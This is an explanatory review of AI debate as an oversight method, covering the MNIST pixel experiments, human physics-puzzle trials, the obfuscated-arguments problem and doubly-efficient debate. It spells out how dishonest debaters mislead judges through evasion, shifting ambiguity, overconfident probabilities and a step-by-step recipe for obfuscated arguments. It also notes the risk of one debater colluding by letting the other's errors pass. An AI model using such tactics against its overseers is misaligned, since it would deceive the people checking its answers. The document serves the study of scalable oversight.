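
Language models in 2018 were too weak to debate in words, so Irving and colleagues used images of handwritten digits from the standard MNIST dataset. Two debaters saw the whole image and took turns revealing pixels to a judge, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. The judge was a small neural network trained beforehand to recognise digits from randomly chosen pixels. It saw only the four or six pixels the debaters revealed, none of them black. The debaters could mislead the judge through their choice of pixels, but they could not lie about a pixel's value.

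A search program, rather than a trained model, chose the debaters' moves. It tried 10,000 continuations before each move and could query the judge without limit, so the debaters came fairly close to the perfect players in the proof.

| Pixels shown | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Honest debater wins, liar may change digit | Honest debater wins, liar must commit to a digit |
|---|---|---|---|
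| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Making the liar commit to one digit at the start helped the honest debater a lot, because the honest debater could then choose pixels that distinguished, say, a 5 from a 6 instead of having to rule out every other digit at once. Cross-examination, which was later added to the rules for debates in words, also aims to stop liars from adapting their story. In the digit debates, the lies that still worked were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9, probably because the debaters could reveal only non-black pixels. An honest debater could not show the judge a black spot where an 8 would have been white.

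### The 2026 rerun

Random pixels are a weak comparison, because anyone who wants the judge to see a 5 will choose pixels that are more informative than random ones, with or without an opponent. Researchers who reran the experiment in 2026 therefore added consultancy, in which a single agent names an answer and chooses all the evidence for it.

They divided each picture into 36 cells and showed the judge four. The judge had again learned only from random cells. Besides digits, they used pictures of clothing and small photographs, and they made an altered version of each set without simple statistical differences between the categories. The agents searched every possible choice of cells. For consultancy and debate, the table gives the share of pictures for which the agent, or the first agent to move in a debate, argued for the right category.

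| Pictures | Judge alone, four random cells | Consultancy | Debate, four turns | Judge's scores averaged over all choices of cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 60.6% | 90.4% | 95.3% | 93.5% |
| Digits, altered | 58.0% | 72.0% | 93.3% | 94.7% |
| Clothing | 66.7% | 72.6% | 79.6% | 79.4% |
| Clothing, altered | 55.6% | 50.6% | 73.6% | 72.5% |
| Photographs | 39.3% | 40.9% | 47.8% | 49.1% |
| Photographs, altered | 31.0% | 31.5% | 40.3% | 44.4% |

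On the original digits, most of the improvement over random cells did not require an opponent. On the other pictures, debate did much better than consultancy, but the last column suggests that the debaters' choice of evidence may not be the reason. The method in that column involves no selection of evidence and averages the judge's scores over all 58,905 possible combinations of four cells. It worked about as well as debate, and better on three of the six sets of pictures.

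The researchers also varied the optimisation pressure by letting an agent pick at random from its best ten or hundred moves instead of always making the best one. As the consultant became more selective, its answers became 3 to 23 percentage points less accurate, because it found the rare sets of cells that fooled the judge. Accuracy under debate barely changed. The opponent seems mainly to have kept the agent away from those cells, and to have added little beyond what averaging would have provided.

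Training a judge on random cells does not prepare it for cells that an agent has chosen. When the researchers trained judges on the evidence that each method produced, and let them see which answer the agent was defending, debate lost its lead over consultancy. Accuracy on digits was 94.4% with consultancy and about 94% with the best form of debate. On the altered clothing pictures, it was 75.5% and 76.2% respectively. Debates with four turns did worse than debates with two, and the researchers could not explain why.

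They also found a problem with letting both debaters give the same answer, as the 2018 rules do. When the second debater could commit at the start to the same digit as the first, neither had any reason to reveal useful cells. A judge that saw only the revealed cells then recognised 58% of digits, slightly fewer than with random cells. When the second debater named its digit at the end instead, the judge recognised between 81% and 88%.

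After the rerun, the original experiment's rise in judge accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% looks like weak evidence that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Much of the rise probably came from showing the judge more informative pixels, and some from protecting a judge that was easy to fool. The judge in the pixel game is limited mainly because it cannot see the full image. Debate may have more to offer when the judge has all the evidence but cannot do the reasoning, as in the proof.

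## Trials with people and the discovery of obfuscated arguments, 2018–2020

Physics puzzles are a harder test of debate than the pixel game, because the judge can read the whole question and still choose the wrong answer. In 2019 and 2020, Elizabeth Barnes, Paul Christiano and other researchers at OpenAI ran debates about such puzzles, with people as both debaters and judges. They kept changing the rules as dishonest debaters found new ways to win, until they encountered a strategy they could not rule out, the obfuscated argument.

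### Physics puzzles for laypeople

In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues start from the problem of hiring a physicist. If the pay depends on how good the answers look to a layperson, the physicist has an incentive to be lazy and give wrong answers. A model that knows more physics than any human would have the same incentive. Rules that get useful answers out of the physicist might therefore also work for the model.

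The puzzles came from the book *Thinking Physics*. In one, an ice cube with a large air bubble floats in water, and the question is whether the water level goes down, stays the same or rises when the ice melts. It stays the same, because floating ice pushes aside its own weight of water and melts into that same weight. Such puzzles need little mathematics but confuse most people. The researchers dropped a question about slinky springs because they had videos of the right answer but no convincing explanation of it.

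One debater honestly defended the correct answer, while the other defended a clearly worse one. The researchers wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. They set the target this high because a small improvement over a baseline would not have shown the systematic advantage for honesty they were looking for.

The first judges were online workers who read finished transcripts, and many rushed. Later judges had to answer all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong. But free-text debates remained unreliable even when very capable, motivated judges spent about an hour on them.

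### Closing the loopholes

The dishonest debaters' simplest trick was to evade questions. In one debate, the honest side asked whether the water level would still be the same if the density of the ice varied. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand and asked a different question. Judges lost track of which points each side had answered.

The researchers responded by giving debates a fixed structure. Both debaters write two to four short claims at the same time, then object to each other's claims. A debater can concede an objection or contest it, and one contested objection becomes the topic of the next round. The rounds continue until the dispute is narrow, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate.

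Under these rules, a debater could still mislead the judge using only true claims. For example, a debater could truthfully say that part of the ice cube is above the surface and that all of it ends up in the water, which suggests that the water level rises. The honest debater had to pick a claim to attack, but none was false. The researchers therefore added a "meta-debate" question to every round about which answer was better, given everything both sides had said. The honest debater could choose this question as the next topic and explain what was misleading.

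Ambiguity was harder to deal with. In a debate about an iceberg with air trapped inside, the dishonest side argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg's displacement increases, so water spills out of the tub. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement increases, but this does not cause a spill. If it includes the air, an increase would cause a spill, but there is no increase. The dishonest side used whichever meaning the opponent was not attacking. With 250 characters per argument, the honest side could not reliably explain this to the judge.

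The remedy was cross-examination, in which the system saves a copy of a debater whenever it makes a statement and the opponent can later question that copy. The copy does not know which part of the argument the debate has moved to, so it cannot choose the most convenient meaning. Barnes and colleagues illustrate this with a claim that there are five prime numbers up to 10, when there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7). The dishonest debater counts three up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10". If the second range includes 5, both counts are right but 5 is counted twice, and if it doesn't, the second count is wrong. Once a copy has said whether the range includes 5, the honest debater knows which error to attack. If different copies give different answers, the honest debater can show the judge the contradiction.

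The researchers could not copy a person, so they devised substitutes. If an answer surprised the opponent, the debaters could go back to the earlier round and replay the debate from there. Alternatively, a teammate who had seen the debate only up to the disputed statement could answer.

Two further fixes concerned the scoring. When a coin toss decided who chose the next topic, the dishonest debater could keep returning to the same question, so that the debate never reached a claim the judge could understand. A debater now gives up a small part of its score to choose a topic, and the debate ends if neither side is willing to do so.

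Debaters also need to be able to say how sure they are. Suppose a certain kind of claim is true 98% of the time. The honest debater says 98%, and the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the win goes to whoever gave the true outcome the higher probability, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. The researchers replaced this with a scoring rule that rewards accurate probabilities. Over 100 such claims, a logarithmic rule gives the dishonest debater a total of about 2 points more than the honest one on the 98 true claims, but about 10.6 points fewer on the two false ones.

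### What cross-examination adds to the theory

In theory, questioning copies of a debater makes debate much more powerful. The halving in the 2018 proof works for a single bank account because the judge only has to consider one balance at the midpoint. For a bank with a billion accounts, there are a billion balances at the midpoint, far more than the judge can read. A dishonest debater could describe them vaguely and fill in the details later to suit the argument.

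With cross-examination, the honest debater can ask a copy of the dishonest debater from the start of the debate for any single balance. If the copies answer consistently, their answers in effect commit the dishonest debater to an unwritten record of every account's balance after every transaction. An honest debater with unlimited computing power knows what the copies would answer and can work out where this record goes wrong. The judge reads only the few balances involved in the last disputed step.

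This extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, which is like NP except that the proof of a "yes" may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. Like the original result, it assumes debaters with unbounded computing power.

Barnes and colleagues suspected that the game might be hard to learn. A debater benefits if its copies agree and its opponent cannot predict them, but the opponent is also a copy of the same model. They compared this to rock-paper-scissors between teams of identical players, where teammates must make the same move but have no secret way to agree on it. They thought the game probably had no equilibrium, meaning no pair of strategies that neither side would want to change.

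### The argument nobody could refute

One debate was about whether water squirts further from one of two pipes. Barnes, who was playing both sides, believed that without friction the distances had to be equal, since otherwise one could build a perpetual-motion machine. For the dishonest side, she used Bernoulli's principle, by which the pressure in a fluid is lower where it flows faster, to argue that one pipe had higher pressure and so sent water further. She was fairly sure that this argument was wrong, but she could not say which step was at fault. Under the rules, an argument that the opponent could not fault counted as correct.

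The judge could have preferred the perpetual-motion argument because it was simpler, but only by weighing two whole arguments against each other. Debate is supposed to make this unnecessary by having the judge settle one small claim.

In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, called this the obfuscated arguments problem. An argument is obfuscated in their sense if:

- both debaters know that its conclusion is false;
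- only a small number of its steps are flawed;
- it is too large for anyone to be likely to find a flaw by checking steps at random;
- neither debater knows where the flaws are, so the honest one can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

An obfuscated argument can defeat debate only if some honest arguments look the same to the judge. These honest arguments are long, a few errors would ruin them, and the honest debater cannot convince the judge that the opponent would have found an error if one existed.

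Irving and others had pointed out years earlier that playing a debate perfectly might take an impossible amount of computation. The new finding was that a dishonest debater can often deliberately create this problem in ordinary language.

### A recipe for obfuscation

Barnes and Christiano describe roughly how to construct such an argument:

1. Start with the answer you have to defend, whether or not it is true.
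2. Choose a related sub-claim that is probably true if your answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong.
3. Make sure that the sub-claim would help your case if it were false and people accepted it anyway.
4. Make sure that it sounds like something an honest debater would say.
5. Argue that it is true and that your answer follows from it. Then repeat the process.

If the answer is wrong and the sub-claims are independent, the chance that k of them are all true is (1/2)^k. This is 3.1% for five sub-claims, 0.1% for ten and about one in a million for 20. With 20 sub-claims, the debater can expect about ten false ones to build on, which makes a false answer easy to defend.

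If the opponent picks a sub-claim at random, the debater defends it in the same way, so the opponent has to guess again at every level. Even if each guess has an even chance of picking a false sub-claim, the chance of guessing right every time falls with each level.

Barnes and Christiano give a version in formal logic. Let F be the false claim, and let A, B and C be statements that are each 50% likely to be true. The debater argues for F by asserting A and "if A then F". To support A, the debater asserts "if B then A" and says that A follows from this. To support "if A then F", the debater does the same with C. An "if … then" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false, so exactly one of the four resulting leaves is false:

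| Which statements are true | The false leaf |
|---|---|
| A is false, B is true | "If B then A" |
| A is false, B is false | "A follows from 'if B then A'" |
| A is true, C is true | "If C, then if A then F" |
| A is true, C is false | "'If A then F' follows from 'if C, then if A then F'" |

If A, B and C are independent, each leaf has a 25% chance of being the false one. Ten levels of splitting give 1,024 leaves and 20 levels give more than a million, but only one leaf is false in either case.

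Even many errors may be impossible to find in a large enough argument. Barnes and colleagues imagine debaters who can count something exactly over short ranges but can only estimate it over long ones. Suppose a dishonest debater overstates a total by 1,000 and spreads the excess evenly, so that each half of the range is about 500 too high. The opponent can't tell which half is worse and picks one at random, so the range still in dispute contains only half of the excess. After 10 rounds the remaining excess is about one, and after 20 the count that the judge finally checks is probably correct.

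### The example of RSA-2048

RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number, published as a challenge, that nobody has factored, but it is easy to show that it has factors. A smaller number, 91, illustrates the method. If 91 were prime, dividing 2^90 by 91 would leave a remainder of 1. The remainder is 64, so 91 has factors, though the calculation does not identify them as 7 and 13. The Miller–Rabin test, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues use in their account of the example, builds on this idea and works quickly for very large numbers.

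Now suppose that two debaters argue about whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors other than itself. The honest debater runs such a test and supplies a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks a number X and argues:

1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X.
2. It has no prime factor above X.

The dishonest debater chooses X so that the two claims seem equally likely to be wrong. The honest debater knows that at least one is wrong, but not which. A debater who could reliably tell which claim was wrong, for this range and then for ever smaller ones, would find a factor after about a thousand rounds. Nobody knows how to do that for a number of this size.

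The dishonest debater can give the same reply about the honest proof, that one of its steps must be wrong but it is hard to say which. Every step the judge checks in the honest argument will be right, but so will almost every step the judge checks in the dishonest one.

Barnes and Christiano think this example is too easy and debate would probably cope with it. Finding an error in a proof about a primality test is much easier than factoring RSA-2048, and the honest debater may be able to explain this to the judge. If a capable opponent can't find an error in the proof, there probably isn't one, whereas failing to find a factor is no evidence that none exist. But the difference is not always so clear, and mathematicians have sometimes believed incorrect proofs for years.

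The example also depends on factoring being hard. In late November 2026, an AI lab was rumoured to have cracked RSA-2048. *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Germany's federal cybersecurity agency was examining the claim. But RSA-2048 was still unbroken on 1 December, according to the monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* (2026). A panel of cryptographers had by then published a statement on findings by Anthropic, but the findings concerned lattice cryptography, a different kind of encryption. The largest challenge number factored so far has 896 bits. Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored it in September with the help of the company's model Claude, which adapted existing software to run on graphics processors (Eisele, 2026, *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*). *Is RSA broken?* estimates that RSA-2048 would take about 35 billion times as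 much work.

If someone found a fast way to factor, the honest debater could name a factor, and this example would no longer work. The problem would remain wherever debaters can prove that something exists without being able to find it. The formal-logic version and the physics debates do not involve factoring.

### Argument trees in physics

Barnes and Christiano report that they could build obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they had been studying. They published three, about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. At the early splits in these argument trees, it is unclear which half contains the mistake, and Barnes and Christiano knew of no easy way to find it except to look at every node.

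The honest arguments for such questions were also long. One honest argument tree already had about 30 nodes when the researchers had expanded less than half of it. Another had more than 20 nodes, and they had reached a leaf in only one branch. The largest disagreement at the leaves was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%, so the judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side. The researchers thought this was probably too much to expect of a judge.

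The bar is so high because of the scoring rule. Suppose the honest debater gives a claim a 99.9% chance of being true and the dishonest one gives it 96%. Under a logarithmic score, the honest debater scores 0.04 points more than the dishonest one if the claim is true and 3.7 points less if it is false. A judge who is less than about 98.9% sure that the claim is true should therefore favour the dishonest debater.

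These trees show that skilled people can construct such arguments when they try. They are weaker evidence that the flaws are hard to find, since the researchers had not systematically shown the trees to other experts.

### What bounded debaters can establish

Barnes and Christiano's case against the original hope for debate rests on four premises:

1. Debaters have limited computation and cannot search a huge argument for errors.
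2. There are obfuscated arguments for some false answers.
3. Some true answers have only arguments that are just as long and just as easily ruined by a few errors.
4. The judge cannot tell these honest arguments from obfuscated ones, either by looking at them or from the opponent's failure to find a flaw.

A judge who accepts long arguments that nobody can fault will accept some false answers, which violates soundness, but rejecting all such arguments would violate completeness because some of the answers they support are true. The judge can safely trust an argument only if random checks would probably find a flaw were the conclusion false, either because the argument is short or because a false conclusion would require many flaws.

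The number of human judgements needed depends heavily on how many leaves must be false for the conclusion to be false. If a conclusion can be false only when at least 10% of the leaves are false, 22 random checks have a 90% chance of finding a false leaf, however large the tree is. If one false leaf among 531,441 can make the conclusion false, a 90% chance of finding it requires about 478,000 checks. Later theorists turned the first case into a formal condition called stability.

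Barnes and Christiano put the limit of debate at the complexity class MA when the debaters can do only polynomial-time computation. MA, short for Merlin–Arthur, is NP with a randomised checker. Merlin writes down a proof, and Arthur checks it using random choices, accepting a small chance of error. MA lies within PSPACE, and most theorists think it is much smaller.

A reader of *Debate update* suggested that both debaters write out their whole arguments beforehand, so that each could look for contradictions in the other's. This works only if the arguments are short enough to write out, which again limits the method to MA. A model trained to imitate human judgement could check every step, so people might not have to judge many themselves. But the computation would still grow with the length of the argument, and Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions have no argument that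 is small or robust enough.

The same problem affects amplification. A person may split a question into sub-questions that the model cannot answer correctly. People cannot always distinguish such a split from one that leads to the right answer unless they expand the whole tree of sub-questions.

### Whether the premises hold

It is hard to dispute that real models have limited computation. The other premises are less certain.

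A judge cannot reliably identify an obfuscated argument by whether it reflects how the debater reached the answer. An honest expert often relies on intuitions and shortcuts that a layperson would not accept, and so has to construct a different argument for the judge. Length does not reliably distinguish obfuscated arguments from honest ones either, since the honest physics arguments were also long.

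The honest debater could also ask for a separate debate about whether the opponent's argument is suspicious. One reply in the discussion of *Debate update* was that this is the obvious next step, but that the reasons for suspicion may be hard to defend. A physicist might say only that, after many similar problems, they feel this approach will get messy. In the RSA example the honest debater has a much better reason, because both debaters understand the mathematics well enough to check a proposed lemma quickly. In a 2025 comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), Barnes still hoped for a protocol that could recognise when debaters understand an argument this well.

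In the same discussion, she gave two reasons the problem might be rare. Her recipe may not work for arbitrary claims, given fairly weak assumptions about what the debaters know, and there may usually be a short, robust argument for what they know. She thought it plausible that the honest debaters in her own trials had used the wrong tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. An argument with several independent supports can survive an error in one of them, but a single error breaks a chain of 30 steps. She also thought exceptions were easy to find. For example, a model that has learned to translate a language without ever seeing a translation may know what a sentence means without having any short argument for it.

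### Whether it happens in practice

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) later held debates about short science-fiction stories that the judge could not read. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, they did not find obfuscated arguments to be a significant obstacle. They note that their debates differed from the physics ones in that debaters wrote free text and could quote the story, and judges could ask questions. Barnes and Christiano had also deliberately used tricky questions to look for the limits of debate.

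These differences make the result weak evidence about harder subjects. In a debate about a story, the honest side can often refute a lie with a single quotation, so neither side needs a long chain of reasoning. Michael and colleagues also acknowledge that their dishonest debaters may have missed strong strategies or given up too easily.

In the 2025 discussion, Irving went further, writing that experiments on scalable oversight since the original trials had been "too underpowered in various ways to detect the problem". Barnes agreed that experimental design matters. A study that looks for a statistically significant improvement over a baseline needs many debates, so each has to be cheap and shallow. She would prefer to use well-trained, well-informed judges who engage deeply with each question, and to require them to reach the right answer very reliably.

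Nobody knows how common obfuscated arguments would be in training. The physics trials covered few questions and did not measure how often these arguments occurred, and the later experiments gave debaters little reason to use them. A model under strong pressure to win might also find them more easily than people do.

### Learning the prior

Barnes and Christiano did not conclude that better rules would solve the problem. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Barnes described the goal as an overseer that knows everything the model knows. Debate can help with knowledge that someone can justify step by step, but models also learn by finding patterns in data, just as a physicist learns to sense that an approach will get messy. For this kind of knowledge, the researchers turned to a proposal called learning the prior, or imitative generalisation.

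The idea is to have a model search for written background knowledge that people could use to make predictions themselves, such as a dictionary and a grammar for an unfamiliar language. Training selects text that people find plausible in itself and that helps them predict known data accurately. People then apply the best text to new questions, and a model learns to imitate their answers. This lets people decide how to generalise from the data to new cases, instead of having to trust whatever a neural network has learned. But the text may be too long for anyone to read, and people would then need debate or amplification to use it.

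## Doubly-efficient debate: writing the whole argument out, 2023–2024

In the debates about physics puzzles, a dishonest debater could win because the honest one had to attack a claim without knowing which claim was false. In November 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a form of debate that avoids this. One debater, Alice, first writes out her whole argument in steps that a person could check. The other, Bob, points to one step, and the judge checks only that step. They called it doubly-efficient debate because the honest debater and the judge both need only limited computation.

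One proposed use was training a model to draft contracts. Misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars, so somebody would normally have to check every passage. With doubly-efficient debate, a person would see only a small, fixed number of sentences, however long the contract.

### Finding one wrong step

Suppose first that people always give the same answer to the same question. Alice and Bob receive a set of instructions, such as a computer program or a plan in ordinary language, that ends in yes or no. Some of the steps require a human judgement. Alice says the result is yes, and Bob disagrees.

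1. Alice follows the instructions and writes down the result of every step. Where a step calls for a human judgement, she writes down what she predicts a person would say.
2. Bob names one step that he considers wrong, along with the earlier results that it depends on.
3. The judge reads only those parts of the transcript and checks the disputed step. If it is a human judgement, a person answers the question.
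4. If the step is right, Alice wins. Otherwise Bob wins.

If the result is yes, Alice can write down the correct result of every step, and Bob has no error to point to. If it is no, her transcript must contain at least one step that doesn't follow from the earlier ones, and Bob can find it by following the instructions himself. Extra computing power doesn't help a dishonest debater, because it can't make a wrong step correct.

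Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that if the instructions take T steps, the honest debater needs O(T log T) time. The judge needs O(l log T) time, where l is the length of a question put to a person, and O(1) human judgements. O(…) means "at most a constant multiple of", so O(1) is a number that does not depend on T, and in this protocol it is one. The logarithms come from tracking positions in the transcript, because doubling its length adds only one bit to each step's address.

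In the argument tree of width 9 and depth 6, Alice must write out answers for all 531,441 leaves and for the 66,430 claims above them. Bob works through the same tree and names the one false leaf, which a person then judges. If Bob objects instead that Alice combined nine answers wrongly, the judge only has to apply the aggregator, which takes no human judgement. But at 50 words per leaf, Alice's transcript would run to about 27 million words.

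Brown-Cohen and colleagues also cover the case where nobody supplies a plan in advance. Alice proposes a solution and a justification for it, and the instructions describe how to check them. For example, a researcher could ask whether caffeine helps students learn and let Alice design the literature review. The guarantee still holds if a person with enough time could have checked everything she wrote.

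People are needed only during training. Once the model is in use, Alice and Bob still debate, and users trust Alice's answer unless Bob points out a flaw.

### When people disagree

In the caffeine review, one step is to leave out studies with clear methodological flaws. People will disagree about some of these studies, so a single correct answer may not exist. The second protocol therefore treats a human judgement as the answer of a randomly chosen person. Each step now goes like this:

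1. Alice states the probability that a person would say yes, for example 75% that a certain study has a clear flaw.
2. Alice and Bob each supply a random number between 0 and 1. They add the two numbers and drop the whole part, so 0.62 and 0.91 give 0.53.
3. If the result is no higher than Alice's probability, the transcript records a yes, and otherwise a no. Here 0.53 is below 0.75, so the study counts as flawed, and later steps build on this.
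4. Bob can accept the step or abort the debate.

If Bob aborts, the judge asks many people the disputed question. Alice wins if the share who say yes is close enough to the probability she stated; otherwise, Bob wins. If Bob never aborts, the last answer in the transcript decides the debate.

Each debater supplies a random number, and the two are combined so that neither debater can choose the outcome. The result is random if either number is truly random and independent of the other. Each debater gets the other side's number from a separate copy of the opponent, a form of cross-examination, so neither can pick a number to suit one already given. Alice therefore can't claim a thousand heads in a row, as she could have under the 2018 rules.

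The guarantee is weaker than before. An honest Alice defending a true claim wins at least 60% of the time, and a dishonest Alice defending a false one wins at most 40% of the time. This rewards honesty on average, but deciding a single question with 99% reliability would require the majority result of about 130 debates.

### How far small errors can spread

Alice can still cheat by a tiny amount at every step. If she shifts each of a million probabilities slightly in her favour, a poll on any one of them will look fine, but together the shifts may change the conclusion. The theorem therefore covers only computations that don't amplify small errors too much.

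The measure of this is the Lipschitz constant K. Let M be the set of instructions, O the way people actually answer, and O′ any other way of answering. M is K-Lipschitz if, for every input:

|P(M says yes with O) − P(M says yes with O′)| < K × (largest difference between O and O′ on any question)

So if K is 2 and no probability is off by more than one percentage point, the chance of a final yes changes by less than two points.

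Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare two statistics about the answers to a yes-or-no question: the share of people who say yes, and whether the number who say yes is odd. Suppose 1,000 people answer and each answer has a 0.1% chance of being recorded wrongly. The expected share moves by at most 0.1 percentage points, but the odd-or-even result is wrong 43% of the time. They consider it almost meaningless to ask people about the second statistic, because one mistake reverses the result.

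The table gives the resources the main protocols need, leaving out constant factors. S is the amount of memory the computation uses. The first row is the halving procedure from 2018, which also works with bounded debaters if they can run the whole computation themselves.

| Protocol | Honest debater's time | Judge's time | Human judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving, answers never vary | T log T | S log T | Fixed number |
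| Full transcript, answers never vary | T log T | l log T | Fixed number |
| Full transcript, answers vary | K² T log T | K² + l log T | K² |

### Twenty million judgements

The last entry in the table hides a large constant. In the original proof, d is 150K, rounded up, and the judge asks for r = 192·d²·log 100 answers to the disputed question, using the natural logarithm. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, use the same constants when they restate the protocol to study how honest transcripts can leak information. For K = 1:

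d = 150

r = 192 × 150² × 4.605 ≈ 19.9 million

Bob wins if the share of people who say yes differs from Alice's probability by at least 1/(4d), which is 1/600 or about 0.17 percentage points.

These numbers make the proof work but were not tuned for practical use. The proof requires an estimate within 1/1,200 of the truth at least 98% of the time, and it uses a general inequality that overstates the sample needed. The usual formula for opinion polls gives about 1.9 million answers for the same precision. An estimate within five percentage points would take only about 540 answers, but the theorem does not cover estimates that loose.

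Brown-Cohen and colleagues also checked the main stochastic result in the proof assistant Lean. The Lean version has somewhat different constants, which they advise readers to trust if in doubt. According to Reservoir's *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, it covers the protocol's correctness and measures time only by the number of oracle queries. In *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, Irving (2023) called the theorem fairly simple and the paper "just a baby step".

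The judge needs the 19.9 million answers only if Bob aborts, and that number does not grow with the length of the computation. But shorter computations would need fewer answers without the debate. Following the instructions once, with one person answering each question, takes at most T answers and gives the right result more than two-thirds of the time. With 531,441 leaves, that is about one thirty-seventh of 19.9 million.

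The number of answers needed also depends heavily on K. Suppose the aggregator in the example tree is "all must hold" and people are certain about every leaf. If they instead have a tiny chance of wrongly answering "no" on each leaf, the chance of a wrong conclusion is about 531,441 times the chance of error on a single leaf. K is therefore about 531,441, and the formula requires more than five billion billion answers. The first protocol needs only one judgement for the same tree because it assumes that people's answers never vary.

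### Whether the second debater is necessary

Classical complexity theory has methods that let a single untrusted prover convince a much weaker judge, but the main theorems behind them fail when the computation relies on a black box such as human judgement. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore use two debaters.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object in *How to Avoid Debate* that debate needs two models of equal ability, one of which is truthful, and that training may not produce such a pair. The theorem does not require equal ability, since an honest debater who can follow T steps wins against an opponent with unlimited computation. But it guarantees nothing if both debaters are dishonest, for instance because Bob has learned to let Alice's errors pass.

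Their alternative uses one model and works if the computation is robust, meaning that its result stays the same when a small fraction ε of the human answers change. In one version, the model first sends checksums of its answers, which make it hard to change the answers later to suit the judge's questions. The judge then spot-checks the answers. The number of checks grows roughly in proportion to 1/ε so, ignoring constants and other factors, it is about a hundred when ε is 1%.

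Spot checks would not reduce the checking needed in the "all must hold" tree, because one false leaf changes the result. Chen and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no single-prover method can work for every computation of this kind. Bob is needed mainly for arguments where errors are rare but decisive.

Chen and colleagues suggest making more tasks robust by rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. Where people mostly agree, this should also lower K in the debate protocol. Alice and Bob would have more answers to predict, but the judge would still check only one step.

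### Can the debaters predict what people will say?

Both protocols depend on the debaters' predictions of human judgement. In the stochastic proof, the honest debater estimates each probability by querying the oracle 192·d²·log(100T) times. For K = 1 and 531,441 steps, this is 77 million queries per step and about 41 trillion in total. A real model would presumably output a probability directly, but for K = 1 the proof requires an honest Alice's estimate to be within a tenth of a percentage point. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that assuming very accurate simulation "may attribute too much power to these systems", and they leave open whether approximate predictions would be enough.

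In *SimBench*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) measured how well 45 language models could predict how groups of people answer multiple-choice questions. They combined 20 datasets on subjects such as moral dilemmas, economic choices and personality. A score of 100 means a perfect prediction, and 0 is no better than treating all answers as equally likely. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten models scored below 0.

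If 80% of people say yes, a guess of 50% is off by 30 points, and a score of 40 means a prediction is still off by about 18. Giving models more time to reason did not help. Training them to follow instructions improved their predictions on questions where people largely agree but worsened them where people are divided, which is where good probabilities matter most for the stochastic protocol.

These models are well over a year old, and larger ones did better, so current models may score higher. Many of the questions were about people's values or personalities, and people may answer more predictably when asked something like whether a study had a control group.

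Later results, however, point to a similar weakness. In *EuroExec* (2026), which concerns business decisions, DeepSeek v4-Pro's ratings correlated better with people's ratings than those ratings did with one another. But the model rated the best answers too high and the worst too low, and it missed much of the variety in human opinion. This could be acceptable in a judge that only needs to rank answers, but Alice has to state the right percentage.

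Some of the error is easy to correct. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026) studies how people rate the severity of cyberbullying comments. An adjustment with just 12 parameters cut the error in a model's predicted distribution of ratings from 0.294 to 0.144, where 0 is a perfect match. Even an ideal model would not have reached 0, because each comment had only five human ratings.

Predicting one particular person's judgements is harder still. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), models that saw examples of an evaluator's past judgements did not do significantly better than always guessing that evaluator's most common answer. These models were also older, but the result matters if the judge is a single expert rather than a random member of a large group.

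Wrong predictions of human answers are most harmful when Alice and Bob both make them, as copies of one model often would. Bob then sees no reason to object, so nobody asks a person and the mistake stays in the transcript. During training, the debaters can learn from human answers only on the steps Bob disputes.

### Why obfuscation fails, and what this costs

An obfuscated argument depends on claims that neither debater can check. In doubly-efficient debate, Alice has to break every claim down into steps that a person could judge, and Bob can then check all the steps with about as much work as it took her to write them.

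In the RSA-2048 example, Alice must now write out an argument that the number has no prime factor below X. Trying every factor would take far more steps than any computer could carry out. The honest side's test takes a few thousand multiplications of 617-digit numbers, which is tedious but feasible to write out.

Requiring the whole argument to be written out also excludes many good arguments, because they are too long. Brown-Cohen and colleagues later gave the example of a model that writes a large change to a program. Under this rule, the model would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. In a recursive debate, where the debaters break down only the disputed claim, it would have to explain just the function that the reviewer questioned. Their 2024 conference slides still listed obfuscated arguments as future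 work.

### Steps that only an AI can judge

A model may reach an answer in far fewer steps than it would need to justify the answer to a person. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, an essay the researchers wrote after the paper, gives the example of a heuristic learned from training data. The model can apply the heuristic quickly, but a justification that people could check might be about as long as the training data.

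*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* addresses the objection that some computations may have no human-checkable version. It appeals to the extended Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a standard computer can simulate any computation with at most a polynomial slowdown. Human judgement is a computation too, so the human-checkable version should be at most polynomially longer. But even a polynomial increase can be impractical. If an argument takes a model 10,000 steps and each step takes another 10,000 to justify to a person, the full transcript has 100 million steps.

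The researchers describe this gap by adding a second oracle that represents what the debaters know. It can answer every question that people can answer and some that they can't, and it can return "I don't know". A program can break each of the oracle's answers into steps that people can judge.

Alice could instead expand only the step that Bob disputes. She writes her 10,000 steps, Bob picks one, and she expands it into 10,000 smaller steps. Bob then picks one of these for the judge to check. Alice writes 20,000 steps this way, compared with 100 million if she expanded every step.

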